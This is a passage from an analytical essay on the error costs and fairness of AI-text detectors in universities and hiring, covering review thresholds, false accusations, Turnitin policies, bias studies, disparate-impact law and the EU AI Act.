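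Epoch AI also found that all three products caught at least 99% of AI passages written from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the AI had five samples of an author's work to imitate. Of the scientific passages written this way, they missed 24% to 29%.

### An inconclusive band

The cost rule requires a decision on every text. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises this and argues for letting a system abstain when it is uncertain. For a detector, that means setting two thresholds, so that the institution takes no action on texts that score below the lower one, acts on texts above the upper one, and has a person review those in between.

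The costs determine the width of the band. Suppose a review costs r and always gives the right answer. Reviewing a text is better than leaving it alone if p × c_FN is more than r, and better than flagging it without review if (1 − p) × c_FP is more than r. If a miss costs 1, a false flag 99 and a review 0.2, the institution should review every text with a probability between 0.2 and 0.998. At these costs, it should almost never act on a detector's result alone, and should use the detector mainly to choose which texts a person reads.

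### Whether a person can check the result

Reviewers make mistakes, and most people are poor at identifying AI-written text. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays, half of which GPTZero had labelled as AI-written. The officers' ratings agreed only moderately with GPTZero's labels, with an area under the curve of 0.70. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

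People who often use AI for writing can be much better at detecting it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by AI. Four who rarely used AI, or did not use it for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. Five who regularly used AI for writing judged 300 articles, half of them AI-written, including some that had been paraphrased or humanized to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, which was AI-written.

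Individually, the five readers were less reliable than their majority vote. Each wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of human-written articles and caught between 59% and 97% of AI articles. One caught none of the humanized articles. A school that relied on a single skilled teacher could therefore get much worse results. At $2 per reader, a panel of five also costs $10 per article.

The panel flagged none of the 150 human articles as AI-written, which is compatible with a true false-flag rate of up to 2%. Those articles all came from professional American publications, and the readers were all native English speakers, so the study does not show how well such a panel would judge language learners' essays. The AI models used in the study are also now old.

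### Why the two checks must err independently

Suppose a reader wrongly suspects 5% of human texts and recognises 90% of AI texts, slightly better than the average of those five readers. If the reader's errors are independent of the detector's, reviewing the reference group's flags reduces false flags from 90 to about 5 and correct flags from 750 to 675. Precision rises from 89% to 99%. In group C, false flags fall from 302 to 15 and precision rises from 65% to 97%.

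Now suppose the reader distrusts the same polished or formulaic phrases that trigger the detector, and so suspects half of the human texts that it wrongly flagged. Then 45 false flags remain in the reference group and 151 in group C, with precision of 94% and 77%. The reader's error rate on human texts in general could still be close to 5%. An institution should therefore test its reviewers on human texts that the detector has already flagged, because their error rate on those texts determines how many false flags remain.

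Readers may make the same errors. Russell and colleagues found that 31% of the skilled readers' explanations for false flags mentioned vocabulary, typically because a human author had used words such as "delve" or "crucial". But the readers tended to look for different clues, which helps explain why their majority vote worked so well.

A second detector is a more doubtful check because it may make the same mistakes as the first. All seven detectors in the 2023 TOEFL experiment flagged the same 18 essays, whereas independent errors would have produced at most about three such essays. Current products may overlap less, but direct evidence is limited. Karr and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.7 between Pangram's and GPTZero's scores before humanization, and *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that the two agreed on 88% of 1,000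 news articles. Two accurate detectors would agree this often even if their mistakes were unrelated, so we can't tell from either figure how much their mistakes overlap.

Reviewers should judge a text before they see its score, and some of the texts they receive should be unflagged so that they don't assume every writer is guilty. Evidence that does not depend on style is even better. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, disclosed AI use and the author's explanation of the work. A writer whose natural prose looks machine-written to both a detector and a reader can still have ordinary drafts.

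## False accusations and missed AI use in education

In education, a false flag can seriously harm one student, while a missed AI text slightly harms many people, most of whom never learn of it. Schools and universities therefore struggle to say how many misses are as bad as one false flag, which is the ratio used in the cost rule.

### Who pays for each error

The harm from a false flag depends on how far the case goes. *General Academic Integrity matters*, staff guidance from Australian Catholic University, lists penalties ranging from mandatory training or a lower mark to zero for a whole unit. The university can also exclude students for up to two semesters, cancel their enrolment or revoke their degree, but only in extremely serious cases. International students whose enrolment ends will usually lose their visa too.

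An investigation can do harm even if no penalty follows. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a survey of 22 students at two Australian universities who had faced a formal investigation. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety during it, and only three had normal scores for depression, anxiety and stress. Longer investigations caused more distress. The exact proportions mean little because the sample is tiny, the students were recalling past experiences, and some of them may have been guilty. But the study suggests that the accusation itself causes a large part of the harm.

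Missed AI use spreads the harm across more people. *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023) describes the real victims as the honest students who get the same credit as those who cheated. Employers and later students also lose out if the qualification stops showing what its holders can do. The student who used AI can be harmed too, because a fluent essay can hide that they haven't followed the course, so nobody offers help until a supervised exam, when it may be too late.

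### Punished in one group, passed over in another

Unequal AI recall is unfair too, though most of the debate about fairness concerns false flags. Suppose 1,000 students in the reference group of the numerical example and 1,000 in group B, whose texts all tend to score lower, each submit one AI-written essay. At the global threshold, the detector flags 750 students in the reference group and 567 in group B. The 750 broke the rule, but they can fairly object that 433 students in group B did the same and kept their marks, compared with 250 in their own group.

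This gap matters most for students who use AI once, perhaps under pressure. If errors are independent, a student who submits three AI-written essays has a 98% chance of being flagged at least once in the reference group and a 92% chance in group B, so writing style makes less difference to whether regular users are punished.

### Forty honest essays

False flags accumulate in the same way. A student may submit 40 pieces of written work during a degree. If the false positive rate is 1% and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

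1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%.

In group C, where the rate is 3.4%, the chance is about 75%. In group B it is about 9%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because one person's texts resemble each other. Suppose that half of the variance in detector scores for the reference group's human-written texts comes from differences between writers, and half from differences between texts by the same writer. The false positive rate across all texts is still 1%, but it is only 0.05% for a writer with an average style and about 10% for a writer whose average score is higher than about 98% of the group's. Over 40 texts, the first writer has a 2% chance of at least one false flag, while the second has a 98% chance and would receive about four on average.

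| 40 honest texts, false positive rate of 1% | Independent errors | Half the variance between writers |
|---|---|---|
| Students with at least one false flag | 33% | 15% |
| Average number of false flags for those students | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Chance that the next text is flagged after one false flag | 1% | 13% |

Correlated errors thus harm a smaller group of students repeatedly. They also make a second flag much weaker evidence than it looks. In this example, the chance of two false flags in a row is about 1 in 800, and about 1 in 100 for the writer with the high-scoring style, whereas a misconduct panel might assume it is 1 in 10,000.

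The 50% share is an assumption, and real errors may be less correlated. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, the share of applicants with a falsely flagged essay was about five times the share of essays that were falsely flagged, close to what independent errors would produce for applicants with five essays each. But those rates are so low and so heavily rounded that the comparison could miss a fair amount of correlation.

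A university gave an autistic student zero for an essay after detection software flagged it, according to *AI and academic misconduct* by the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, and the university had accepted then that the student hadn't used AI. The student argued that the software was biased against their writing style. The OIA upheld the complaint because of failings in the process, and the university then reconsidered and found no misconduct.

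As a simple precaution, a university can run the same detector on work the student wrote under supervision before treating a flag as evidence. If that work also scores high, the flag is weak evidence that AI wrote the disputed essay. A low score is less informative, because people write differently in exams.

### Turnitin's trade-off

Many universities have never chosen a threshold, because their detector comes with Turnitin's plagiarism software and Turnitin sets the threshold. Turnitin's *Understanding false positives within our AI writing detection capabilities* gives a target of less than 1% false positives. Chechitelli, in *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences*, says that figure applies only to documents in which the detector marks at least 20% of the text as AI-written. The false positive rate for individual sentences is about 4%, so a highlighted sentence is much weaker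 evidence than the document's score.

After launching its AI detector in 2023, Turnitin put an asterisk on results below 20%, raised the minimum length from 150 to 300 words, and changed how it handles first and last sentences, where it had seen more false positives. It also ran the detector on 800,000 academic texts from before ChatGPT, according to THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023). That sample is large enough to establish an average false positive rate, but a small group could still have a rate of 3.4% when the average is below 1%.

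This caution means that the detector misses some AI-written text. In Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026), Turnitin's vice-president of AI, Josh Johnston, describes this as a deliberate trade-off but gives no figure for how much it misses. Under the 20% rule alone, a student could have AI write a sixth of an essay without Turnitin reporting a score.

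The same article reports that Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University, tested Turnitin on 81 essays. It flagged none of the fully human essays. It often overestimated the share of AI text in essays with 15% to 40%, and consistently underestimated it in those with 70% to 100%. The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how serious a breach is, even when Turnitin correctly detects AI use.

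A 1% false positive rate may be strict enough for choosing which essays to review further, but it is too loose for finding a student guilty of misconduct. In the numerical example, where AI wrote 10% of the texts, that rate was the best choice only if a false flag was about 1.3 times as bad as a miss. Few people would consider a false misconduct finding so little worse than a missed case of AI use.

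### When the score becomes the case

Turnitin advises against using its score as the sole basis for action against a student. Many universities have the same rule, but staff don't always follow it.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that Australian Catholic University (ACU) recorded nearly 6,000 alleged cases of misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript was marked "results withheld" while she waited, and she believes this was part of the reason she didn't get a graduate position. A paramedic student supplied dozens of pages of evidence to contest a report that marked 84% of an essay as AI-written. ACU says that it immediately dismissed any case where Turnitin's detector was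 the only evidence, but documents obtained by the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, indicate that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone.

The number of false accusations at ACU is unknown. The university calls the 6,000 figure "substantially overstated" and says it dismissed about a quarter of referrals, but some of those students may have used AI, and some whom it found guilty may have been innocent. ACU also says that AI accounted for only about half of confirmed breaches. If AI accounted for 90% of referrals, as the documents indicate, then AI referrals led to a confirmed breach far less often than other referrals did.

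In the New York case *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, Marber (2026) annulled a university's decision against Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, that followed a disputed Turnitin score. Newby had written an essay with help from a tutor in the university's own support programme, and Turnitin gave it a score of 100%. His professor gave him a zero and reported him, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was mild, but a second alleged offence could have meant expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. When a detector's errors are correlated across a student's essays, a student whose style has triggered one false flag would have good reason to fear another.

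About 14 months after the accusation, the court ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Judge Marber found that a later email from the professor had undermined the charge. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, ignored two other detectors that rated the essay as human, and let the same official decide both the case and the appeal. Marber did not find that Newby wrote the essay without AI, although CBS News says the court did, and did not assess Turnitin's accuracy, so the ruling is a precedent about fair procedure. The two other detectors were weak evidence, since a student can keep trying free tools until one rates the essay as human.

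Ombudsmen and regulators take a similar position. OIA's *Casework note* puts the burden of proof on the university. It asks decision-makers to understand the limits of detection software and to consider whether they might be biased against the style of a disabled student or one whose first language is not English. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), advice from England's exams regulator, treats detection tools as one source of evidence and tells exam bodies to consider both false positives and false negatives. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, goes further. Its guide calls detecting AI use with certainty "all but impossible", according to Future Campus' *TEQSA signals end to tolerance of AI assessment inertia*.

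These rules protect students from an unfounded verdict but do much less to prevent unequal suspicion. If every flag leads to a meeting, honest students in group C will attend more than three times as many meetings as those in the reference group, even if the university clears all of them. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, describes one such meeting. The student was asked only why their writing might look AI-generated, and was told that everyone present knew how unreliable the technology was. The university dropped the case a week later.

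### Why universities have switched detection off

Vanderbilt University made one of the best-known early decisions in 2023. It had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, so a 1% false positive rate implied about 750 false flags (Do, 2026, *AI detectors and the fairness gap*). Washington State University (WSU) made the same argument when it cancelled its contract in February 2026. It had checked 148,547 assessments in one term, which implied about 1,485 false flags at the same rate (Davis, 2026, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*).

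Both calculations slightly overstate the number of false flags because they treat every paper as human-written. If 10% of WSU's texts were AI-written, there would be about 1,340 false flags. More importantly, a count of false flags is hard to interpret without the number of correct ones. If the same detector caught 75% of those AI-written texts, it would also correctly flag about 11,000. The totals are a good argument against punishing students on a flag alone, but a weaker one against using flags at all.

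At WSU, a third of hearing-board cases about AI between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had offered only a detector result as evidence. The students in these cases were not necessarily innocent, but instructors were evidently making accusations on this basis even though WSU already banned detector results as sole evidence.

ACU switched its detector off in March 2025, and the University of Waterloo stopped using Turnitin's AI detection that September. Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites cost, unreliability and bias against students whose first language is not English, and reports that in internal tests the tool more than once rated human text as 100% AI. *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin's AI Score* (Nozulela, 2025) reports that the University of Cape Town followed in October,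 under a policy that puts AI literacy and assessment design ahead of what it calls automated surveillance.

Some universities have moved away from Turnitin for reasons other than its error rates. The University of New England in Australia turned detection off in February 2026 because it no longer needed it. Its students may use AI freely in learning tasks, and the tasks that certify their ability take place under controlled conditions. The University of Southampton dropped Turnitin over the possible use of students' work to train AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026).

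Many arguments about bias still rely on the 2023 TOEFL experiment. Do's article and *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) both cite its 61% false positive rate, although the experiment did not test Turnitin. A better reason for a university to act on bias is that the product it pays for has no published error rates by group.

### Permitted editing and disguised cheating

A newer objection is that detectors catch the wrong kind of AI use. Karr and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 642 published research abstracts. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve each abstract, improve it using the full article, or write a new one from the article alone. They scored all versions with Pangram and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5, before and after running them through Undetectable AI, a humanizer.

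| Share flagged | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 15% | 9% |
| Abstract improved by AI, 2013–2015 | 64% | 38% |
| Abstract improved by AI, 2023–2025 | 80% | 49% |
| New abstract written by AI | 97% | 84–85% |
| All AI versions after humanizing | 2–3% | 4% |

Many universities allow students to polish their own prose with AI but forbid them to submit text that AI wrote. The table suggests that neither detector can enforce such a rule. If three students polish their drafts with AI for every one who submits a fully AI-written text, about 71% of the texts Pangram flags among them would be permitted, assuming its rates for recent abstracts. Changing the threshold barely helps, since raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of polished recent abstracts that Pangram flagged from 85% to 80%.

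Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing with AI carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer. Their data support the direction of this claim, but the contrast is slightly overstated. The polishing went further than the light correction many universities have in mind, and only 3% to 4% of the polished abstracts were still flagged once humanized. The results therefore mainly reflect a difference between people who disguise their AI use and people who don't. This is still a serious problem for universities, because a student who believes the editing is allowed has no reason to disguise it.

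The near-total failure on humanized text may not hold for every humanizer. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram missed at most 5% of texts disguised with StealthGPT, a different product. Karr and colleagues studied published abstracts rather than student essays, and did not look at whether anyone was punished.

### The case for keeping detection, and the reply

The best argument for detection is that the alternatives either catch less AI use or are harder to put in place. After WSU decided to cancel Turnitin's AI detection, a post in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) described the tool as a useful checkpoint that prompted staff to compare an essay with a student's earlier writing. It pointed out that online and writing-heavy courses cannot easily move to in-person assessment. Without a detector, staff have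 to rely on their own suspicions, which may be no fairer and have no error rate to audit. Staff also miss a lot of AI-generated work. DESIblitz reports that when University of Reading researchers submitted such work to their own university's assessments, it went undetected 94% of the time.

The University of Melbourne has kept its AI detector. In *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*, the university argues that critics often cite poor free tools and wrongly assume that a high score automatically leads to an allegation.

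Detection plausibly also deters students who would otherwise cheat, even if it catches only some of those who do, but the effect is hard to measure. Do cites UK surveys in which the share of undergraduates putting AI-generated text directly into assessed work rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026. Detectors did not prevent that rise, though it might have been steeper without them. Humanizers weaken deterrence most for the students who plan to cheat. Honest students may also change how they write to avoid being flagged.

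Even with a perfect detector, a university could not hold a fair hearing for every flag. *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026) cites Turnitin data showing that 10% of Australian submissions contained more than 80% AI-written text. At that rate, WSU's 148,547 assessments would include nearly 15,000 such texts in a single term, whereas ACU fell behind with fewer than 6,000 referrals in a year. A university would have to ignore most flags or decide them without a fair hearing.

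Supporters of supervised assessment argue that universities should stop policing unsupervised essays. *Making AI work for students* (2026), a report by England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, gives them new support. It draws on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. According to Goldbach's *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026), the report found that students can use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own. Supervision reduces both false accusations and missed AI use because the evidence no longer depends on writing style.

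Reforms that require fewer resources are less effective. Assignments built around realistic tasks are a popular alternative to exams, but Jisc, which advises British universities on technology, cites research in which AI-generated answers to such assignments passed. Asking students for drafts helps for now, but the University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* warns that common AI tools can easily generate drafts and revision histories.

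Supervision also has drawbacks. Future Campus' *From Compass to Map* (2025) mentions the vulnerability of fully online courses and the risk of a return to exams. Ofqual adds that removing internet access can prevent students from showing the research skills a task is meant to assess.

Oral checks can also be unfair to the same students as detectors. In one OIA case, an international student received a zero after an oral examination and complained that the long delay since submission had affected their recall. The ombudsman upheld the complaint. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes another case, in which a second-language speaker of English told the examiners about looking up synonyms on Google, and the panel treated this as a confession to paraphrasing with AI.

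I think universities should spend their money on supervised assessment for the work that decides whether a student passes, and use detectors, if at all, to choose which other essays deserve a closer reading. A viva on the content of the work, held within days of submission, is a reasonable next step. But universities should record viva outcomes by group too, because a nervous second-language speaker can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

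## False flags and missed AI use in hiring

A student accused of using AI usually hears about it and can respond, but a job applicant whose cover letter triggers a detector may never get a reply. The employer rarely learns when a flag is wrong, and loses little from the mistake.

### Where detectors meet applicants

Winston AI markets its detector to recruiters for checking cover letters and written assessments, and Pangram's *Why Recruiters Need AI Detection* adds résumés. An employer could also run a detector on answers to screening questions, take-home tasks or writing samples. Some of these texts are more suitable for detection than others. A screening answer may be far shorter than Turnitin's 300-word minimum, and a résumé is mostly fragments and stock phrases. A writing sample is usually longer, and the applicant's own writing ability is more likely to matter in a job that asks for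 one.

There is little good evidence on how many employers use detectors. The closest figure comes from Ulster University's 2025 survey of graduate employers in Northern Ireland, in which 64% had not considered detection tools, although half suspected that candidates were using AI. At most 36% had considered them, and presumably fewer used them. ResumeGeni's *AI Detection Tools Recruiters Actually Use in 2026* argues that adoption is far lower than vendors imply. It cites a survey by the human resources body SHRM, in which only 27% of organisations used AI for any part of recruiting. Surveys disagree widely, however, so 27% is not a reliable upper limit on detector use. O'Bannon (2026), in *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, reports that 87% of hiring managers in another survey used AI somewhere in recruitment.

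None of the main audits reports error rates by group for job applications. The closest evidence from a real selection process is the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, which found no gap between international and domestic applicants but could have missed a twofold difference. An employer should therefore ask the vendor for error rates by group on job applications, and treat the detector as untested for this purpose if the vendor has none.

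Surveys of recruiters cannot measure how often applications are falsely flagged. Greenhouse, a hiring software company, surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries. According to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), 90% believed they had turned away real candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often did so. These are beliefs about decisions made by people as well as software. Some of the rejections may not have been false flags, because a "real" candidate may also have used AI. Greenhouse also has a commercial interest in the results, which it used to promote AI interviews.

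### Rules that applicants may not know

Many employers allow AI help or have no clear rule about it, but a cover letter that one employer accepts can lead another to reject the candidate. *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (ISE, 2025) found that 46% of the British student employers surveyed had no problem with candidates using AI at some stages, and another 29% advised against it but took no action. The survey also found that 45% had given applicants no guidance on when AI use was appropriate. Among employers that allowed AI, 61% accepted it for cover letters or CVs. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a survey of 600 American hiring managers in which nearly 20% would reject a candidate over an AI-generated résumé or cover letter.

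This uncertainty affects many applicants. Gartner (2025) found that 39% of candidates had used AI in their applications in late 2024, and half of those, or about 20% of all candidates, had used it to generate text for a cover letter. Some of them probably rewrote the text heavily, and use may have grown since.

An employer that permits AI-written cover letters has no reason to run a detector on them. Failing to detect AI use in these letters does no harm, so no detector score justifies a rejection when the harm of misses is weighed against the harm of false flags. The employer may still want to restrict AI in a writing test, but it has to tell applicants first, or it will mainly reject people who broke a rule they had never been shown.

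### What each side loses

Suppose 300 people apply for a job and nine get an interview, in line with the three in 100 that Greenhouse reports. If a detector wrongly removes one honest applicant at random, there is a 97% chance that the employer would not have interviewed that person anyway. Otherwise, the tenth-best applicant gets the interview instead, and the employer loses only the difference in quality between the two, while the rejected applicant loses any chance of the job.

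Missing an AI-written cover letter is also a modest loss for the employer. The letter is weaker evidence of the applicant's own ability, and it may win an interview that a better candidate would otherwise have had. Both errors can therefore leave the employer with a slightly worse shortlist. The employer might reasonably consider them equally bad, or a miss worse if interviews are expensive, but an honest applicant would probably consider a false flag much worse.

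The next table shows how much this disagreement matters in the numerical example. The employer chooses one threshold for everyone, based on the reference group's scores and a base rate of 10%.

| Cost of a false flag, in misses | Best threshold | AI texts flagged, reference group | Honest applicants flagged, reference group | Honest applicants flagged, group C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 94% | 7.1% | 16.7% |
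| 1 | 2.23 | 78% | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 3.00 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

An employer that considers only its own losses would choose one of the first two rows, while an applicant who considers a false flag ten times as bad as a miss would want the third. Even a careful, unprejudiced employer can choose a threshold that is worse for applicants, because most of the harm from a false flag falls on them.

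Honest applicants benefit from detection because undetected AI letters compete with theirs. A false flag also frees an interview place, which often goes to another honest applicant. If false flags were random, they would do each person little harm. Someone with a 3% chance of an interview at each of 100 employers has about a 95% chance of getting at least one, and losing a random 1% of those applications to false flags barely changes that.

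A detector will normally give the same letter the same score every time. If all 100 employers used the same detector and threshold, 1% of the honest applicants who reused one letter would get no interviews, and the other 99% would be unaffected. In group C, 3.4% would get none. If only half of the employers used the detector, a flagged applicant's chance of at least one interview would fall from 95% to 78%. This is a good reason for a stricter threshold than a single employer's costs alone would justify, particularly if a few products come to dominate the market.

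### Errors that nobody reports

Students' complaints and appeals reveal some false accusations in education, but this happens much less in hiring. Employers' failure to reply to candidates has reached a three-year high, according to Fortune (2026), and an applicant who hears nothing cannot tell whether a detector, a recruiter or stronger competition was responsible. By contrast, Sally McGraw, the ghostwriter who believes she lost a job because of a detector, knew that her sample had been flagged.

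Employers cannot easily see their mistakes either, because they learn most about the people they interview. Only 21% of recruiters in a survey cited by Axios (2026) were "very confident" that their systems were not weeding out qualified candidates. A large employer could check by sending a random share of flagged applications to recruiters without showing them the flag. If these applicants did as well as unflagged ones in later stages, the detector would be reducing the number of applications without improving the shortlist. This test would not reveal who had used AI, so the employer would still need texts of known origin to measure the false positive rate.

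NHS Employers' *Guidance on the use of artificial intelligence in candidate applications* (2025) advises British health service employers not to use unproven detection tools or automatically reject applicants on suspicion of AI use. If a candidate still looks suitable, it recommends a conversation to check their knowledge. Such conversations are sensible for a shortlist of 20 but hard to offer to hundreds of applicants, which is one reason an employer might want a detector.

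### When a person suspects AI

False flags still occur without a detector, because recruiters form their own suspicions. In BCG's *UK Employers Seek Typos to Spot AI-Written Applications*, a survey of 250 British business leaders, 66% said it was easy to detect AI use in applications, and 69% preferred applications with minor mistakes. Their confidence is poor evidence of skill, as it was for the inexperienced readers Russell and colleagues tested.

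NHS Employers lists stilted language, too many semicolons and long sentences with unusual vocabulary as signs of AI use. Native speakers who write formally and careful second-language writers can easily produce all three, so a recruiter may suspect many of the same honest people that a detector would flag.

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman's *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports three online experiments on suspicion of AI use, with 940 participants after exclusions. Each participant read press releases by four fictional freelancers, judged whether AI had written them and rated how likely they would be to hire each freelancer. The freelancers' names and photographs suggested different genders, races or nationalities. Every press release was human-written, but in half of them the researchers had edited three sentences to sound more like AI.

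| Freelancer presented as | Share of judgements that AI wrote the text |
|---|---|
| Man / woman | 42.2% / 35.3% |
| White / Black | 40.2% / 37.2% |
| East Asian / white American | 42.0% / 35.1% |

All of these judgements were false flags, and participants made them far more often than a good detector would. The participants were members of the public whom the researchers had primed to think about AI, so recruiters may do better. The difference between Black and white freelancers was not statistically significant, but the differences by gender and nationality were.

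The nationality gap was no longer statistically significant when Kadoma and colleagues added writing style to the analysis. This does not mean that style explains the gap, because participants saw both styles equally often for both groups. The second analysis also allowed the gap to differ by style, so it may have tested the gap within only one style, using less data. The evidence of a nationality bias is weak, but stronger than the second analysis suggests.

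Hiring ratings fell from about 75 out of 100 at the lowest level of suspicion to about 40 at the highest. Suspicion may not have caused the whole drop, since people who dislike a text may be quicker to blame AI for it. Hiring ratings did not differ significantly between groups at the same level of suspicion, but a group that is suspected more often can still lose more jobs. If suspicion did cause the whole 35-point drop, and people suspected one group seven percentage points more often than another, the extra suspicion would lower that group's average rating by about 2.4 points.

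Chu, Men and colleagues (2024), in *Nationality, Race, and Ethnicity Biases in and Consequences of Detecting AI-Generated Self-Presentations*, found a similar bias in a preregistered experiment in which 644 Americans judged personal statements for college applications. Linguistic style influenced participants most, but they were also more suspicious of international students, especially when a statement contained AI-sounding features. Among applicants labelled as domestic students, they were more likely to suspect those presented as Asian or Hispanic.

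Suspicion also led participants to rate applicants as less competent, sociable and moral, and less likely to succeed. The study concerns college admissions, but a similar effect is plausible in hiring because cover letters are also self-presentations. Unlike a recruiter, a detector given only the text cannot be influenced by an applicant's name or nationality. Employers that ask recruiters to review a detector's flags should therefore hide both from them, or the review may add a new bias to the detector's own.

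Dupree and Liang (2026) hypothesise in *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* that observers are more likely to see AI use by marginalised people as a sign of incompetence. The experiments on freelancers support this only in part. Participants suspected men more than women, and did not suspect Black freelancers significantly more than white ones.

### What the four-fifths rule would miss

American employers often check for unequal hiring outcomes with a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines. A selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This rule works poorly for a detector that most people pass.

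At the global threshold in the numerical example, the detector wrongly flags 1% of honest applicants in the reference group and 3.4% in group C. Their pass rates are 99% and 96.6%, a ratio of 0.98. This satisfies the rule's minimum of 0.8, although the detector wrongly rejects group C's honest applicants more than three times as often. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if group C's false positive rate exceeded 20.8%.

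In practice, the employer would see an even smaller difference, because it does not know which applicants are honest. Suppose each group sends 10,000 applications, of which 1,000 are AI-written. The detector passes 9,160 from the reference group and 9,131 from group C, a ratio of 0.997. The AI texts that the detector misses almost hide group C's extra false flags.

The rule can also signal a problem when error rates are equal. If the university in the admissions study had rejected every applicant in the last cycle whose essay GPTZero flagged, 31% of international applicants and 61% of domestic ones would have remained, a ratio of 0.51. Yet there was no evidence that false positive rates differed between the groups. Such a gap is a good reason to question the policy, but it cannot show whether the detector makes more mistakes about one group.

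### American law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both intentional and unintentional discrimination by employers. If a selection method disproportionately excludes people of one race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, an applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. Title VII does not list second-language status, so a claim about language learners would probably have to rest on national origin or race.

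The four-fifths rule does not settle such a case, because the guidelines allow smaller differences to count if they are statistically and practically significant. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court also held that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory pass-or-fail step, so an employer could not defend a biased detector by showing that it hired a fair share of each group. The employer would also have trouble explaining why even an accurate guess about who wrote a cover letter is relevant to a job that involves little writing.

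An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, but few will have the evidence if they don't know that a detector was used.

Some state and local rules go further. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell applicants about its use. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. New York City requires annual bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, a category that could include a detector that rejects applicants by itself. Those audits compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, so, like the four-fifths rule, they could miss the gap in false flags. Setting a different cutoff for each group may not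 solve the problem, because it raises legal questions of its own.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. This probably includes detectors that screen cover letters. In education, the high-risk category covers systems for evaluating learning outcomes and for monitoring or detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. Software that monitors exams for cheating clearly fits. It is less clear whether the category covers a detector used on an essay written at home, because the essay may not be a "test" and the detector does not grade it.

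The Act also exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. An employer might claim this exemption if a recruiter reviews every flag, but the claim would be weak if the recruiter nearly always accepted the flags. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. Cooley reports that this law entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those in employment and education, now apply from December 2, 2027. They will require human oversight and information for the people affected, among other things. EU data protection law already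 restricts significant decisions made without any human involvement, which can include automatic rejection of a job application.

The Omnibus may also make detectors easier to audit. Measuring error rates by ethnicity requires sensitive personal data, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing such data for certain kinds of bias detection.

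## What a separate threshold for each group can correct

A separate threshold can correct a group's error rates when its human and AI scores are shifted by the same amount, so they remain as well separated as in other groups. In the numerical example, Group B's human and AI texts both score 0.5 lower than the reference group's, so the global threshold of 2.33 catches 57% of its AI texts instead of 75%. A threshold of 1.83 for Group B would catch 75% of its AI texts and wrongly flag 1% of its human texts, the same rates as in the reference group.

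### Why this works for group B

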